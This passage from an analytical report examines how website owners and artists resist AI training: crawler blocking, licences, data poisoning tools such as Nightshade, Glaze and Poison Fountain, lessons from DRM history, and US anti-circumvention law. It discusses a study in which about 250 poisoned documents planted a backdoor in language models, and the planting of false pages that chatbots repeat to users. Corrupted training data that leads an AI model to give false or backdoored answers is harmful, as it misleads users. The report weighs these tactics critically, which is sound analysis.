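| The largest sites | under 3% | 20–33% |
| News sites among the largest | 3% | nearly 45% |

No single company was blocked from that much text. Among C4's largest sources, sites accounting for 25.9% of the text blocked OpenAI, but sites accounting for only 9.8% blocked Google's AI crawler, and 1% blocked its search crawler. The restrictions also came too late to affect copies that companies already had.

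Blocking has remained common. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, a 2025 study, found that 10.6% of the million most popular websites, and 25.2% of the top thousand, fully blocked OpenAI's training crawler, GPTBot, in August and September 2025. The study counted sites, while Longpre and colleagues counted text, so its results can't show whether the earlier growth continued.

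Liu and colleagues set up test sites and found that seven of the eight well-known crawlers that visited obeyed robots.txt, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl. ByteDance's crawler ignored it, as did most crawlers that fetch pages for AI assistants. Robots.txt therefore works better for keeping pages out of training data than out of live answers, through which false stories have reached users.

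Cloudflare can enforce a refusal because it handles the traffic itself. By its own account, its network serves about 20% of the web. It introduced one-click blocking in September 2024, and a million of its customers chose it. In July 2025 the company began blocking training crawlers by default on new domains, according to *Content Independence Day, one year on* by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear. By December 2025 it had counted 416 billion blocked requests from AI bots, the trade site Search Engine Land reported. That is roughly 2.7 billion a day. The total is a poor measure of how many people are protesting, because crawlers can request the same page repeatedly and some owners never chose to block them.

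In July 2026 Cloudflare divided AI traffic into three kinds: search, training, and agents that act for a person in real time. Cloudflare (2026) announced that from 15 September, new domains would block training crawlers and agents by default on pages with advertisements. The plan also covered crawlers that collect pages for several purposes at once, such as Googlebot, unless their operators let site owners separate the uses (The Next Web, *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline*, 2026).

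Before the end of September, Cloudflare dropped its plan to block Googlebot on sites that refuse AI training. Rijo (2026), in *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training*, reports that a site's refusal is now written as a rule in robots.txt, and that Microsoft's Bing plans to honour it from early 2027. Google and Apple already honour such opt-outs, according to Southern (2026), in *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot*. Owners must again trust these companies to respect their requests. This matters most with Google, whose crawler reaches 3.2 times as many pages as OpenAI's by Cloudflare's count.

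Rijo also reports that 17% of sites on Cloudflare block AI training, while under 1% block search. Most owners who block training evidently still want people to find them through search.

### Whether blocking and licences replace poisoning

Blocking is the better tool for a website owner who only wants to stay out of training. It needs no maintenance, shows readers no false text, and lets the owner change their mind later. These advantages probably explain much of the gap between a million Cloudflare customers and about a dozen Reddit threads in which someone claimed to run Poison Fountain, though the two counts come from very different groups.

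Artists can't switch to blocking as easily. More than 78% of the artists' websites that Liu and colleagues checked ran on one of eight hosting services, and only one of these, the paid version of Wix, let customers edit robots.txt freely. Artists who post on Instagram or ArtStation don't control those sites at all. A Glaze cloak also stays in the file wherever other people copy it, so blocking is unlikely to replace Glaze.

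Paid licences have mostly gone to large publishers. Liu and colleagues found that 484 popular sites removed their restrictions on GPTBot between August 2023 and October 2024. Many belonged to publishers that had announced deals with OpenAI, such as Condé Nast, Dotdash Meredith and Stack Exchange. These deals pay the company that owns the site, not, in Stack Exchange's case, the users who wrote the answers. Smaller owners may eventually earn something from Cloudflare's Pay Per Use scheme, which pays when a page contributes to an AI answer. Its early partners, the AI search firms Ceramic.ai and You.com, don't include any of the largest AI developers.

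Licensing would also leave some complaints unanswered, because a model trained entirely on licensed pictures could still take artists' jobs. In the Glaze survey, most artists' main concerns included having their work taken without permission or payment, and one participant would have had "no problem" with a system that paid artists and asked them first. But of the professionals Jiang and colleagues surveyed, about 80% believed they were competing with generative AI, 54% said it had reduced their income, and 90% said it had reduced their opportunities to earn.

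Opt-outs can also provoke people. The illustrator Eva Toorenent compared them in Communications of the ACM to burglars who say that "if you ask nicely, we won't break into your house". Licences are therefore more likely to reduce protest among publishers than among artists.

Blocking AI crawlers may alone make models slightly less reliable. Longpre and colleagues expect crawls that respect robots.txt to contain less news and more text from shops and organisations. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that reputable news sites kept adding AI crawlers to their block lists up to May 2025, and that their actual blocking matched their stated rules more closely than misinformation sites' blocking did. Liu and colleagues found that some popular misinformation sites even invited AI crawlers in. A developer that honours every refusal and buys no licences would have a larger share of text from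 people who want to influence its model.

### What developers disclose

Developers still need recent text from the web, but they disclose little about how they clean it. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* (2025), the researcher Stella Biderman says companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are "incredibly secretive" and avoid revealing details of pretraining because of competition and copyright risk.

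Fortune does point to one disclosure, the documentation for an open-weights model released in 2025, in which OpenAI says it filtered harmful content out of the pretraining data, especially dangerous biological knowledge. This confirms that a major developer can screen a whole training set by subject. However, a filter for hazardous biology wouldn't remove text about an invented baseball team, and the statement doesn't explain how OpenAI deals with false text.

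The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's template, from July 2025, covers public collections, licensed data, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data, as well as how the developer respects opt-outs. It doesn't require developers to report how much poisoned material they found. Even a complete summary would therefore show an artist which large sites a company had crawled, but not whether Nightshade images had passed the company's filters.

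Companies have said very little about the protest tools by name. Meta, Google, Stability AI and OpenAI did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about Nightshade in 2023, according to a report on the University of Nebraska Medical Center's website. In 2024 the magazine contacted the makers of DALL·E, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, and only OpenAI answered. Its spokesperson wouldn't discuss poisoning directly but said the company was making its systems "more robust against this type of abuse". 80 Level's *OpenAI Describes Artists' Use of Glaze & Nightshade as "Abuse"* took this as a sign that the tools work, but a company might describe an ineffective attack in the same way. No major developer appears to have commented publicly on Poison Fountain.

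This silence is weak evidence for either side, since a company would gain little by announcing that poisoning had or had not damaged its models. Anthropic's participation in the 250-document study shows only that it takes poisoning seriously as a security problem.

OpenAI has also responded to the artists' complaint by adding safeguards that refuse some requests for the styles of living artists. The University of Cambridge notes that OpenAI did so after users flooded social media with pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli in 2025. The safeguards reduce the need for Glaze against OpenAI's product, but they can't stop someone from fine-tuning an open model at home.

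### Poisoning as bargaining power

Before generative AI became popular, researchers at Northwestern University, including Nicholas Vincent, proposed that the public use its data to bargain with technology companies. MIT Technology Review's *How to poison the data that Big Tech uses to surveil you* (2021) explains their reasoning that a company's algorithms are worthless without enough of the right data. People can withhold their data (which the researchers call a data strike), poison it, or give it to a competitor. "Ultimately, that is a way the public can gain power," Vincent says in the reprint by Hao (2023).

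The Nightshade team hopes to make licences the cheaper option, which relies on the same kind of pressure. For that to work, the developer has to notice the damage and be able to negotiate with someone who can end it once they agree. So far there is no public evidence that any developer has noticed such damage. A publisher that blocks GPTBot meets all these conditions, because the missing pages are obvious, the publisher's name is on the site, and removing one rule restores access. Anonymous poisoners meet none of them, and they can't recall a picture that a company has already stored or promise that other people will stop.

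An organised group could do better. A union of illustrators, for example, could poison its members' new work and offer clean copies under licence. *Sync or Sink*, a study of coordination that Vincent later co-wrote, shows how much such a group would depend on its members following instructions correctly. Poison Fountain has central control, but its organisers aren't looking for a deal.

Hao's article raises another objection, that poisoning may simply create more work for content moderators and for the people who clean and label training data. If so, the company pays some of the cost in wages, but the extra work falls on people who had no say in the scraping.

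### Poisoning as civil disobedience

The Monash University academics who defend poisoning as civil disobedience place it in a long history of sabotage. In Stuff, they mention hotel workers who put salt in sugar bowls and farm workers who broke machinery during labour disputes. People used similar tactics against computers before chatbots existed. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, notes that people have used make-up and costumes to defeat facial recognition.

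These precedents differ in who is harmed. Face paint mainly protects the wearer, as a cloak protects a painter's style. Salt in a hotel's sugar bowl spoils a guest's coffee to put pressure on the hotel, and a false answer planted in a chatbot likewise harms users to put pressure on the developer. The argument for the first kind of act is self-defence, while the second needs a grievance serious enough to justify harming customers. The Monash academics suggest that mass unemployment, threats to elections or the loss of privacy could be serious enough. But they overstate what poisoning can do, because they apply the 250-document backdoor result to models' answers in general.

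They also cite the philosopher John Rawls, who called civil disobedience "one of the stabilising devices of a constitutional system". Rawls meant breaking a law openly, accepting the legal consequences and appealing to the majority's sense of justice. Rosa Parks's refusal to give up her seat fits that description, as does much of the boycott that followed. Tens of thousands of people stopped riding the buses for 13 months, which is more like a data strike than data poisoning.

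Most data poisoning is largely covert. Nightshade's makers are open about their tool, but they advise artists not to label the images they treat with it, and the people behind Poison Fountain remain anonymous. Rawls's account of civil disobedience requires protesters to act publicly, but announcing the poison helps the company remove it.

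## The record of digital rights management

Film studios, record labels and game publishers have spent about thirty years trying to control what people do with published works, a problem artists now face with AI companies. They used digital rights management (DRM), which puts technical locks on copying. They had far more money than any illustrator, and the law supported them. People still broke nearly every lock they released, but some of the locks were worth having anyway.

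### Why copy locks are hard to build

Most DRM relies on encryption, which works well when a sender and a recipient want to hide a message from somebody else. A film studio, however, has to let a customer watch a film while stopping that same customer from copying it. The studio therefore sells the customer an encrypted film and supplies the key inside a disc player or an app. Designers hide the key as well as they can, but a customer with enough skill and patience can find it. Even if nobody does, a camera can record the film from a screen, and a microphone can record the music from a loudspeaker.

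In *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* (2002), Biddle, England and colleagues at Microsoft argued that copy protection fails once one skilled customer breaks it, because everyone else can download the unlocked copy. They assumed that a few users will always get a widely sold work in a form they can copy, that people will copy works that interest them, and that fast connections link those people. They concluded that sellers had to compete with pirates on price and convenience. Stronger protection might even drive customers away, since pirated copies have no restrictions.

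### DVDs and the discs that replaced them

Studios protected DVDs with the Content Scramble System (CSS). Each licensed maker of players received its own key, and any of these keys could unlock any disc. In 1999 programmers found that one company's software player left its key exposed. That October Jon Lech Johansen, a 15-year-old Norwegian, published DeCSS, a program that unscrambled DVDs. Other programmers soon found that the encryption was weak enough for an ordinary computer to work out the keys without a leak.

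The studios couldn't switch to a better lock because the players already in people's homes supported only CSS, so they went to court. In 2000 a New York judge barred the hacker magazine *2600* from posting DeCSS or linking to it, relying on anti-circumvention law, which forbids breaking such locks or distributing tools that break them. An appeals court upheld the ruling in 2001. The code remained easy to find, and some opponents printed it on T-shirts. The law was more effective against businesses. 321 Studios, an American company that sold DVD-copying software in shops, lost in court in 2004 and closed the same year. DVD sales kept growing for several years after CSS was broken, since most customers continued to buy or rent discs.

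The industry protected HD DVD and Blu-ray discs with the Advanced Access Content System (AACS), which let studios press new discs that no longer worked with a player whose key had leaked. In February 2007 a member of an online forum published a key that opened every disc sold up to then. The licensing body sent legal demands to websites that printed the key, and in May users of the news site Digg posted it so often that the site's managers stopped deleting it.

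The licensing body also revoked the leaked player keys, so owners of those players had to install an update before they could watch new films. Someone extracted the replacement key from a preview disc about a week before discs that used it went on sale. Changing the key could not protect discs that people already owned, just as updating Glaze cannot protect images that people have already downloaded.

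### The music watermark that Felten's team removed

The case closest to Glaze and Nightshade is the watermark that the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a consortium that included the big record labels, planned to add to music recordings. Approved music players would look for the mark and reject unauthorised copies. Like a cloak, the mark had to be imperceptible to people and survive processing, such as compression and editing.

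In September 2000 SDMI invited the public to try to defeat its technologies. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, took part with colleagues there and at Rice University. According to *Reading Between the Lines*, by Craver, McGregor and colleagues, the challenge covered four watermarking technologies and two other security measures, all without documentation. For each watermark, contestants received one music clip with and without the mark, and a second clip only with it. They had to remove the mark from the second clip without spoiling the sound. Comparing the two versions of the first clip revealed what the mark had changed, which in one case was a pattern of faint echoes. The team reported that it had defeated all four watermarks in the three weeks of the challenge.

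LightShed used the same approach against Glaze and Nightshade, training a network on matched pairs of clean and protected pictures. Felten's team had one matched pair for each watermark, while anyone who downloads Glaze can make thousands.

Artists have one advantage over SDMI, because a cloak doesn't need anyone's cooperation. SDMI's watermark had no effect unless a music player checked for it, so a manufacturer could defeat it by not checking. A cloak misleads any model that processes the picture in roughly the way the tool's makers expected, even if the model's developer doesn't know about Glaze.

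Contestants could receive the cash prize only if they kept their results secret, according to Slashdot, and Felten's team declined it. On 9 April 2001 SDMI's lawyer, Matthew Oppenheim, wrote to the researchers that publishing could expose them to legal action under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the American law that contains the anti-circumvention rules. Stereophile's *SDMI Applies Legal Pressure to Suppress Hacks* reported that the letter had leaked and that one website was already offering the full paper.

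Felten (2001) announced on 26 April that the team would not present its paper at a Pittsburgh workshop that day as planned. The workshop's reviewers had enthusiastically recommended the paper. The team presented it that summer at a security conference in Washington. IT World Canada reported that Felten considered this only a partial victory, because the organisations that had tried to suppress the paper would probably keep trying. SDMI's watermark never became a standard feature of music players.

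When researchers broke Glaze, its makers released a new version of the tool instead of threatening legal action. Most people who build protection tools for artists are academics, who benefit from open publication and have no product revenue to defend.

### Sony BMG's hidden software

Ordinary CDs have no copy protection, and most CD players could not have run any. In 2005 the record label Sony BMG tried to protect its discs by installing software on customers' computers. Halderman and Felten analyse the two systems it used, XCP and MediaMax, in *Lessons from the Sony CD DRM Episode*.

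XCP hid itself with a rootkit, a technique that intruders use to hide programs from a computer's owner, and malware writers soon used the same rootkit to hide their own files. MediaMax installed files even if the customer rejected the licence agreement. Halderman and Felten found flaws in both systems that weakened the copy protection and exposed customers to serious security and privacy risks. Public anger led to a class action, and Sony BMG recalled millions of discs.

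The software put customers who bought genuine discs at risk, but not pirates, because songs downloaded from file-sharing networks came without it.

### Why record labels unlocked their downloads

Locks on music downloads were less dangerous but still a nuisance. According to Zhang (2014), in *Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail*, a customer who bought a song from Apple's iTunes Store in 2003 could copy it to any iPod in the household but had more trouble moving it between computers. Songs from one company's store often didn't play on another company's device and could become permanently unusable if the store closed.

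In April 2007 EMI became the first major label to sell its whole catalogue without DRM. Barney Wragg, who was responsible for the decision, told Zhang that DRM made music cumbersome to use and that "there was never a form of DRM that can protect against flagrant piracy". Other labels were so displeased that they stopped inviting Wragg to industry meetings. By April 2009 EMI's three main rivals had done the same.

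Zhang used the two years in between as a natural experiment. The sample contained 5,864 albums by 634 artists, all released before EMI's decision. Zhang used a difference-in-differences method, which compares the change in EMI's digital sales after April 2007 with the change in the other labels' sales over the same period, so that anything affecting the whole market cancels out. Removing DRM raised digital sales by about 10%, with estimates between 8% and 13% depending on the albums and controls included.

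Lower-selling albums sold about 30% more without the locks, while the best-selling albums gained nothing. Zhang argues that people discover obscure music when friends share it, whereas everyone already knows the hits. Some artists, such as Al Green, had albums with both EMI and another major label. After EMI removed its locks, these artests' lower-selling albums at other labels also sold better, although they were still locked. The gain therefore can't come only from unlocked files being more useful.

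The 10% figure treats every album equally, so it doesn't necessarily mean 10% more revenue. In Zhang's sample, albums that sold more than a million copies in their first three years accounted for over 69% of sales, and albums that sold fewer than 50,000 accounted for 2%. Wragg did recall a rise of about 10% in EMI's digital sales. The study also depends on one company's decision, so other changes at EMI in 2007 could have affected the result, although Zhang found no clear upward trend in EMI's relative sales beforehand.

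### Denuvo and the value of a few weeks

Copy protection for computer games has had more commercial success. Denuvo, an Austrian company owned by Irdeto, sells software that makes this protection hard to tamper with. Crackers often needed weeks or months to defeat it.

William Volckmann of the University of North Carolina estimated how much revenue publishers save by delaying a crack. According to KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release*, Volckmann studied 86 games with Denuvo that came out on Steam, a large online game shop, between September 2014 and the end of 2022. Volckmann lacked sales figures, so the study estimated revenue from the number of user reviews and players. Publishers lost about 20% of revenue if a crack appeared in the first week and about 5% if it appeared after six weeks, according to Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy*.

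After twelve weeks, a crack made practically no difference, because games earn so little by then. Heise's *Games* adds that more expensive or better-reviewed games were not cracked sooner than others. That makes the comparison more credible, since the results would be misleading if crackers had always started with the most promising games. All the games Volckmann compared had Denuvo, so the study can't show how many customers refused to buy a game because of it. Volckmann suggested that publishers could remove Denuvo after twelve weeks with little loss, and might gain customers who dislike it.

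Zhang and Volckmann studied different situations, which is why they seem to disagree about whether DRM raises revenue. Labels sold the same songs on CDs without DRM, so a pirate could get any song without breaking the DRM on its download. A game with working Denuvo protection had no unprotected version for pirates to share. DRM helps the seller only while nobody can get the same work elsewhere without it. For the same reason, cloaking a painting does little good if the artist posted an uncloaked copy five years ago.

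Denuvo lost most of its ability to delay cracks in 2026. Crackers began using a hypervisor, a program that runs beneath the operating system and lets them control what the game detects about the computer. Before that, according to Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass*, people had considered Denuvo difficult or nearly impossible to crack. TechSpot reported that crackers had bypassed *Resident Evil Requiem* and *Crimson Desert* within hours of release. PCGamesN's *Denuvo dealt major blow* reports that crackers claimed to have bypassed every Denuvo game except those for virtual-reality headsets.

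According to TweakTown's *Hypervisor-based bypasses defeat Denuvo with day-zero cracks*, pirates who use the method have to switch off an important protection on their own computers, which leaves them more exposed to malicious software. Irdeto promised stronger versions for the affected games.

In September 2026 Denuvo sued an anonymous cracker called voices38, who was defeating its protection by an older method. Van der Sar, in *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker 'voices38' for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM*, reports that the complaint covers 26 games and appears to be the company's first against a cracker in an American court. Denuvo doesn't own the copyright in any of the games, so it relied on anti-circumvention law. The suit may have frightened other crackers, since the group behind the hypervisor bypasses reportedly disbanded later that month after a member mentioned legal risk, according to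 TweakTown's *Piracy group behind hypervisor-based Denuvo bypasses disbands following Denuvo's lawsuit against voices38* (2026).

The lawsuit has not stopped voices38. Denuvo first wanted 46 requests for data about the cracker's accounts, and the court approved nine, as Frank (2026) reports in *Denuvo gegen Voices38*. Reddit, Discord and Steam's operator, Valve, provided nothing that identified the cracker. One Steam account disappeared on the day the court approved the requests, according to Van der Sar's *Denuvo Fails to Unmask Game Cracker 'voices38', Eyes Private Tracker and Crypto*. In late November Denuvo asked the court for more time, until 15 March, and Sobiraj (2026) notes in *Denuvo versus voices38* that the cracker was still releasing new work.

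### Streaming and control of the device

Streaming services have the most durable protection, partly because they never give the customer a copy to keep. A service such as Netflix sends encrypted video only to apps and televisions that meet its technical requirements, and it reserves its highest picture quality for devices with secure hardware. It can change the keys, update the app or close the account at any time. A subscriber with an outdated app may therefore lose access, whereas a DVD owner could keep using an old player for twenty years.

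Pirates still copy and share streamed films. In December 2025 the pirate library Anna's Archive announced that it had copied about 86 million audio files from Spotify. Such copies do limited harm to a service whose customers pay mainly for a huge catalogue, a search box and playlists that work on every device. In 2002 the Microsoft researchers had recommended competing with pirates in this way.

Legal pressure has mattered most when the people breaking copy protection could be identified and had something to lose. It closed 321 Studios and delayed Felten's paper, but it could not remove DeCSS from the internet or identify voices38. Secrecy and technical skill protect an individual from the law far better than they protect a company with offices and shareholders.

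### How cloaking and poisoning compare with DRM

The table compares DRM with the two main forms of protest. The differences in the middle rows matter more than the similarity in the first row.

| Feature | DRM | Cloaked pictures | Poisoned text and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people still have to receive | The film, song or game | The picture | Usually a readable page |
| Who controls the equipment that uses the work | Partly the publisher and its partners | The AI developer or imitator | The AI developer |
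| Whether the owner can change the protection later | Yes for streams and many games, no for discs | No, once someone has a copy | Yes on a live page, no in a stored copy |
| What happens if protection fails once | Everyone can use the unlocked copy | An imitator can use that picture | Little, if other poison still gets in |
| Whether the owner learns of the failure | Usually, because pirates share the result | Rarely | Rarely |
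| Which side has more money | The publisher | Usually the developer, but not always a home imitator | The developer |

DRM and data-poisoning tools both have to leave a work that people can still see or hear. Recording a song from a loudspeaker gets around its encryption, and running text-recognition software on a screenshot gets around ShieldFont. Purification exploits the same weakness in cloaked pictures. The history of DRM gives no reason to expect a cleverer perturbation to solve this problem permanently.

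Artists also lack the main advantage that made some locks last. A streaming service decides which devices may play its films, while an artist has no say over which feature extractor a developer uses or whether the developer cleans pictures before training on them. Irdeto can also send out an update that strengthens the protection on games people have already bought, but Glaze's makers can't do the same for pictures already online.

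Poison Fountain is more like a streaming service, because its operator can change the material on every participating site at once. However, the operator cannot control what happens after a crawler has stored a page. People who write false pages for AI search engines have much the same ability to respond as Denuvo.

A film lock that stops 99.9% of customers still fails, because the other 0.1% can supply everyone else, but a developer's filter can miss some poison and still succeed. If 1% of a crawl were poison and a filter caught 99.9% of it, the remaining poison rate would be about 0.001%, which would hardly affect a model's general quality unless the damage shrank unusually slowly as the rate fell. Backdoors are an exception, because the same filter would let through 250 of every 250,000 poisoned documents, and about that many were enough to plant a backdoor in experiments.

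Unlike publishers, protesters don't have to protect every copy. A publisher loses control of a film after a single leak, but raters judged Glaze effective for most artists when only a quarter of their pictures were cloaked. Poisoners who add false pages to the open web can also make work for every developer who trains on it, because each has to check a shared pool that anyone can contaminate. But just as one crack serves every pirate, one published detector or list of poisoned sites would serve every developer.

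AI developers also differ from pirates in how easily they can substitute one work for another. A pirate who wants *Hogwarts Legacy* will not accept another game, so somebody had to break that game's copy protection, Denuvo. The developer of a general image model can skip pictures that look protected, so cloaking may keep an illustrator's work out of a large model more reliably than Denuvo keeps a game off pirate sites. Someone imitating a particular painter is more like the pirate, because other painters' work is not a substitute.

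Hobbyists with ordinary computers broke locks that the film and music industries had paid for, because the hobbyists needed to succeed only once. People who remove protection from images have the same advantage, and some also have the staff and computing power of a large company. The protesters can't make up for this by spending more, as Irdeto can when it funds a new version of Denuvo.

A publisher usually knows when its copy protection has failed, because pirates share the cracked copy and often boast about it. A game publisher can then demand a better product or stop paying for Denuvo. An artist may never learn that a developer has started removing the cloaking from pictures, and could go on spending hours on protection that no longer works.

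Delay is less useful to artists than to game publishers. A game's copy protection has succeeded if it lasts three months, but an illustrator's style may be valuable for decades. Delay helps more with work that has a short commercial life, such as designs for a film due out in the summer.

Like DRM, data poisoning tools can harm bystanders. Buyers of Sony BMG's discs took on a security risk that pirates avoided, and ShieldFont can similarly mislead blind readers more than it hinders a company. Zhang's results suggest that such tools could also hurt the owners who use them. Restrictions on sharing hurt little-known musicians most, and a font that hides a page's real words from search engines would probably hurt unknown writers more than famous ones. Cloaking mostly avoids this problem because people can still find, view and share a cloaked picture.

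People who poison data face less pressure to stop than record labels faced to drop DRM. EMI dropped it partly because it annoyed EMI's own customers, and Sony BMG's customers could sue. False answers from a poisoned chatbot would annoy the developer's customers, and the person who poisoned it would lose no sales. Data owners may abandon tools that make their own pages worse for readers, as labels abandoned DRM on music, but people who post false text elsewhere have no similar reason to stop.

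Publishers used the law against people who broke their digital locks and against researchers who studied those locks. Artists face different opponents. A hobbyist who copies a painter's style at home is about as hard to reach legally as the anonymous cracker voices38. A large AI developer, like 321 Studios, has a known address, assets to lose and a public product, so legal rules that did little against anonymous crackers could affect it much more.

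## The law on poisoning and on removing protection

A large AI developer is easier to sue than an anonymous game cracker, but that helps an artist only if removing a cloak breaks a law. In the United States, the law most likely to apply is section 1201 of the copyright statute, the anti-circumvention rules that the DMCA added in 1998. Congress wrote it with copied discs and software in mind, and it is a poor fit for a slightly altered painting.

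### Whether a cloak counts as a lock

Section 1201 covers two kinds of protection. An access control, such as a password on a music service, keeps people from reaching a work without permission. A copy control lets people reach the work but limits copying or other uses that copyright reserves to the owner. The table is based on the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 of Title 17* (2026) and leaves out the exemptions.

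| Type of protection | Bypassing it | Supplying tools to bypass it |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | Illegal | Illegal |
| Copy control | Legal in itself | Illegal |

If a cloak is only a copy control, a company that removes it does not violate section 1201, but the company may still infringe copyright by what it does next.

Under the statute, printed in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*, a measure "effectively controls access" if people normally need to apply some information, process or treatment, with the owner's authority, to reach the work. The key that unlocks a DVD is the standard example. The measure doesn't have to be strong. The judge in the DeCSS case rejected the argument that DVD encryption was too weak to count, so the published attacks on Glaze wouldn't disqualify it.

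According to Chambers' *DMCA Section 1201 Claims*, a California federal court held in *Hattler v. Ashton* (2017) that the DMCA's rule on access does not cover technology that lets people reach a work and only restricts copying. Under that holding, the rule would not cover Glaze, because anyone, including a crawler, can open a Glazed painting, and there is no authorised way to restore the original.

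Glaze's makers, Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023), suggested otherwise in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*. They wrote that applying Glaze "likely qualifies" as an opt-out and as a measure to control access, though they left open whether section 1201 covers it. The best argument for their view is that Glaze hides the artist's style from the model, which receives features of a different one, while a person still sees the painting. A developer would answer that the model still gets the whole picture and misreads only its style, which copyright doesn't protect.

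The definition of a copy control fits cloaks better. It covers anything that "prevents, restricts, or otherwise limits" the use of an owner's rights. A cloak can't stop anyone from copying the file, but it can spoil an imitation. It has arguably protected the artist's right to control adaptations if the imitation would have been close enough to a particular painting to infringe, but not if the imitation would have borrowed only the style, which copyright doesn't protect.

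This would be awkward for artists because a company could clean their pictures without breaking section 1201, while a student who published the cleaning software might break it.

Developers can also avoid the circumvention issue. Dropping a cloaked picture from the training set doesn't bypass its protection. Section 1201 doesn't require makers of computing products to design them to respond to any particular protection, which would help a developer whose strengthened feature extractor ignores perturbations. Filtering out Poison Fountain's invented facts doesn't raise the issue, because false pages don't restrict access to anything or prevent copying.

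The legal case is stronger for the protective fonts than for Glaze. The statute's examples of circumvention include descrambling a scrambled work, and Sans AI scrambles text and supplies the font that makes it readable. A court could treat that font as the "information" a reader needs. A developer who ran text recognition on a screenshot would reply that the browser had already unscrambled the page with the owner's permission.

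A separate rule, section 1202, forbids removing copyright management information, such as an author's name or the terms for using a work, if the remover knows or should know that this will help or hide infringement. Sans AI's hidden notice refusing consent might count as such information. A perturbation alone probably wouldn't, because it conveys no information.

### Robots.txt and barriers that stop only machines

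Recent suits over web scraping have tested how far section 1201 protects pages that anyone can read. Ziff Davis, the publisher of Mashable and CNET, alleged that OpenAI's crawler had ignored its robots.txt files. A federal judge in New York dismissed the claim in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* and compared the files to a sign asking visitors to "keep off the grass" (Stein, 2025). A crawler can fetch such a page without a key or process, and ignoring a request isn't circumvention, which requires disabling a barrier.

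Stein distinguished an earlier Pennsylvania case in which robots.txt had caused the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, to block access to them. In a separate order, Stein refused to let Ziff Davis add fuller allegations about how OpenAI understood robots.txt and had changed its crawler's handling of it. A US site owner therefore can't rely on section 1201 to enforce robots.txt, at least in that court.

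Real barriers have done better in court. Google protects its results pages with SearchGuard, which uses browser tests and puzzles to try to keep out automated visitors. SerpApi sells access to Google's results anyway, and its customers include the AI answer engine Perplexity. Reddit, whose posts appear in those results, sued both companies. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) reports that the court let the main section 1201 claims go ahead. The court rejected the companies' argument that SearchGuard couldn't control access to text that people can read freely, because the system distinguishes people from machines, much as a door with facial recognition might open only for residents.

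That reasoning helps owners who want to exclude only machines, but it doesn't extend to Glaze. SearchGuard keeps a machine from getting the page, while Glaze leaves the file available and is meant to limit what a model can learn from it. The same court dismissed Reddit's copy-control claim because SearchGuard affects who gets the text but not how they use it. A cloak is meant to affect use and doesn't restrict access.

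Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers has dismissed Google's suit against SerpApi twice. In July 2026, she permanently dismissed the claim over search results that contained no copyrighted material (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Judge Gonzalez Rogers dismisses Google's DMCA anti-circumvention claim v. SerpApi*, 2026). Google then relied on content that it licenses from others. On 9 November, she ruled that Google had not shown that the owners of that content authorised SearchGuard, and gave it until 30 November to amend the complaint. She did not rule that SerpApi's scraping was lawful (Schwartz, *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping*, 2026), and she accepted Google's argument that disguised browsers, rotating internet addresses and automatic puzzle-solving amount to circumvention (Novaknown, *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second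 Time*, 2026).

Artists who cloak their own paintings have what Google lacked, since they own the copyright and chose the protection. Site owners who use an enforced block, such as Cloudflare's, have a better case than those who rely on robots.txt. The law may also protect some tarpits. If a site shows people the real article and sends suspected crawlers into a maze, a crawler that poses as a person to get the article has arguably bypassed an access control, but one that stores the maze has not.

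All these rulings came before trial, when judges assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. Reddit still has to prove its case.

The record labels' dispute with Suno, which makes AI-generated music, is closer to the question about cloaks. The labels say that Suno broke section 1201 by extracting songs from YouTube for training, although anyone can play them there. Authors Alliance's *Suno, Yout, Perplexity AI and §1201* (2025) reports that Suno had filed a brief in an older appeal by Yout, a service for downloading from streaming sites. That appeal was still undecided in November 2025, nearly two years after it was argued. If YouTube's barrier to downloading is an access control, section 1201 can protect works that anyone can view, but anyone relying on Glaze would still have to show that Glaze is a barrier.

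### Whether the bypass has to lead to infringement

Courts of appeals disagree about whether breaking an access control is illegal when no copyright infringement follows. In *Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004), a company made universal remote controls that got past the changing code on Chamberlain's garage door openers. The Federal Circuit ruled for the remote maker because it read section 1201 to cover only bypassing that has a reasonable connection to the rights copyright protects, and customers were entitled to open their own garages.

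The Ninth Circuit rejected that limit in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010). MDY sold a program that played the online game World of Warcraft automatically and evaded Blizzard's software for detecting such programs. The court held that the ban on bypassing access controls creates a separate right, which can be violated even if no one infringes copyright. But it found that the detection software didn't control access to the game code on players' own hard drives, because players could read that code without going through that software. An artist's cloaked picture is more like that code, because people can view it without removing the cloak.

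This disagreement matters to AI developers because training may itself be lawful. In June 2025, two federal judges in California held that Anthropic and Meta had made fair use of authors' books by training language models on them. Fair use is the American rule that allows some copying without permission. In the Anthropic case, Judge William Alsup did not excuse the company for building a library of pirated copies. In the Meta case, Judge Vince Chhabria wrote that training without permission would often be illegal because a model's output could flood the market for the originals, but he found that these authors had not proved such harm. Earlier that year, a judge in Delaware rejected a fair use defence from Ross Intelligence, which had used a rival's legal summaries to build a competing search tool. Appeals may change any of these results.

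Under the *Chamberlain* rule, a developer whose training is fair use could probably lawfully remove even a genuine access control. Under *MDY*, the same developer could win on copyright and still be liable for bypassing the control. *MDY* is a Ninth Circuit decision, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters in that circuit. The court that heard Reddit's case did not choose between the two rules because it found a sufficient link to infringement anyway.

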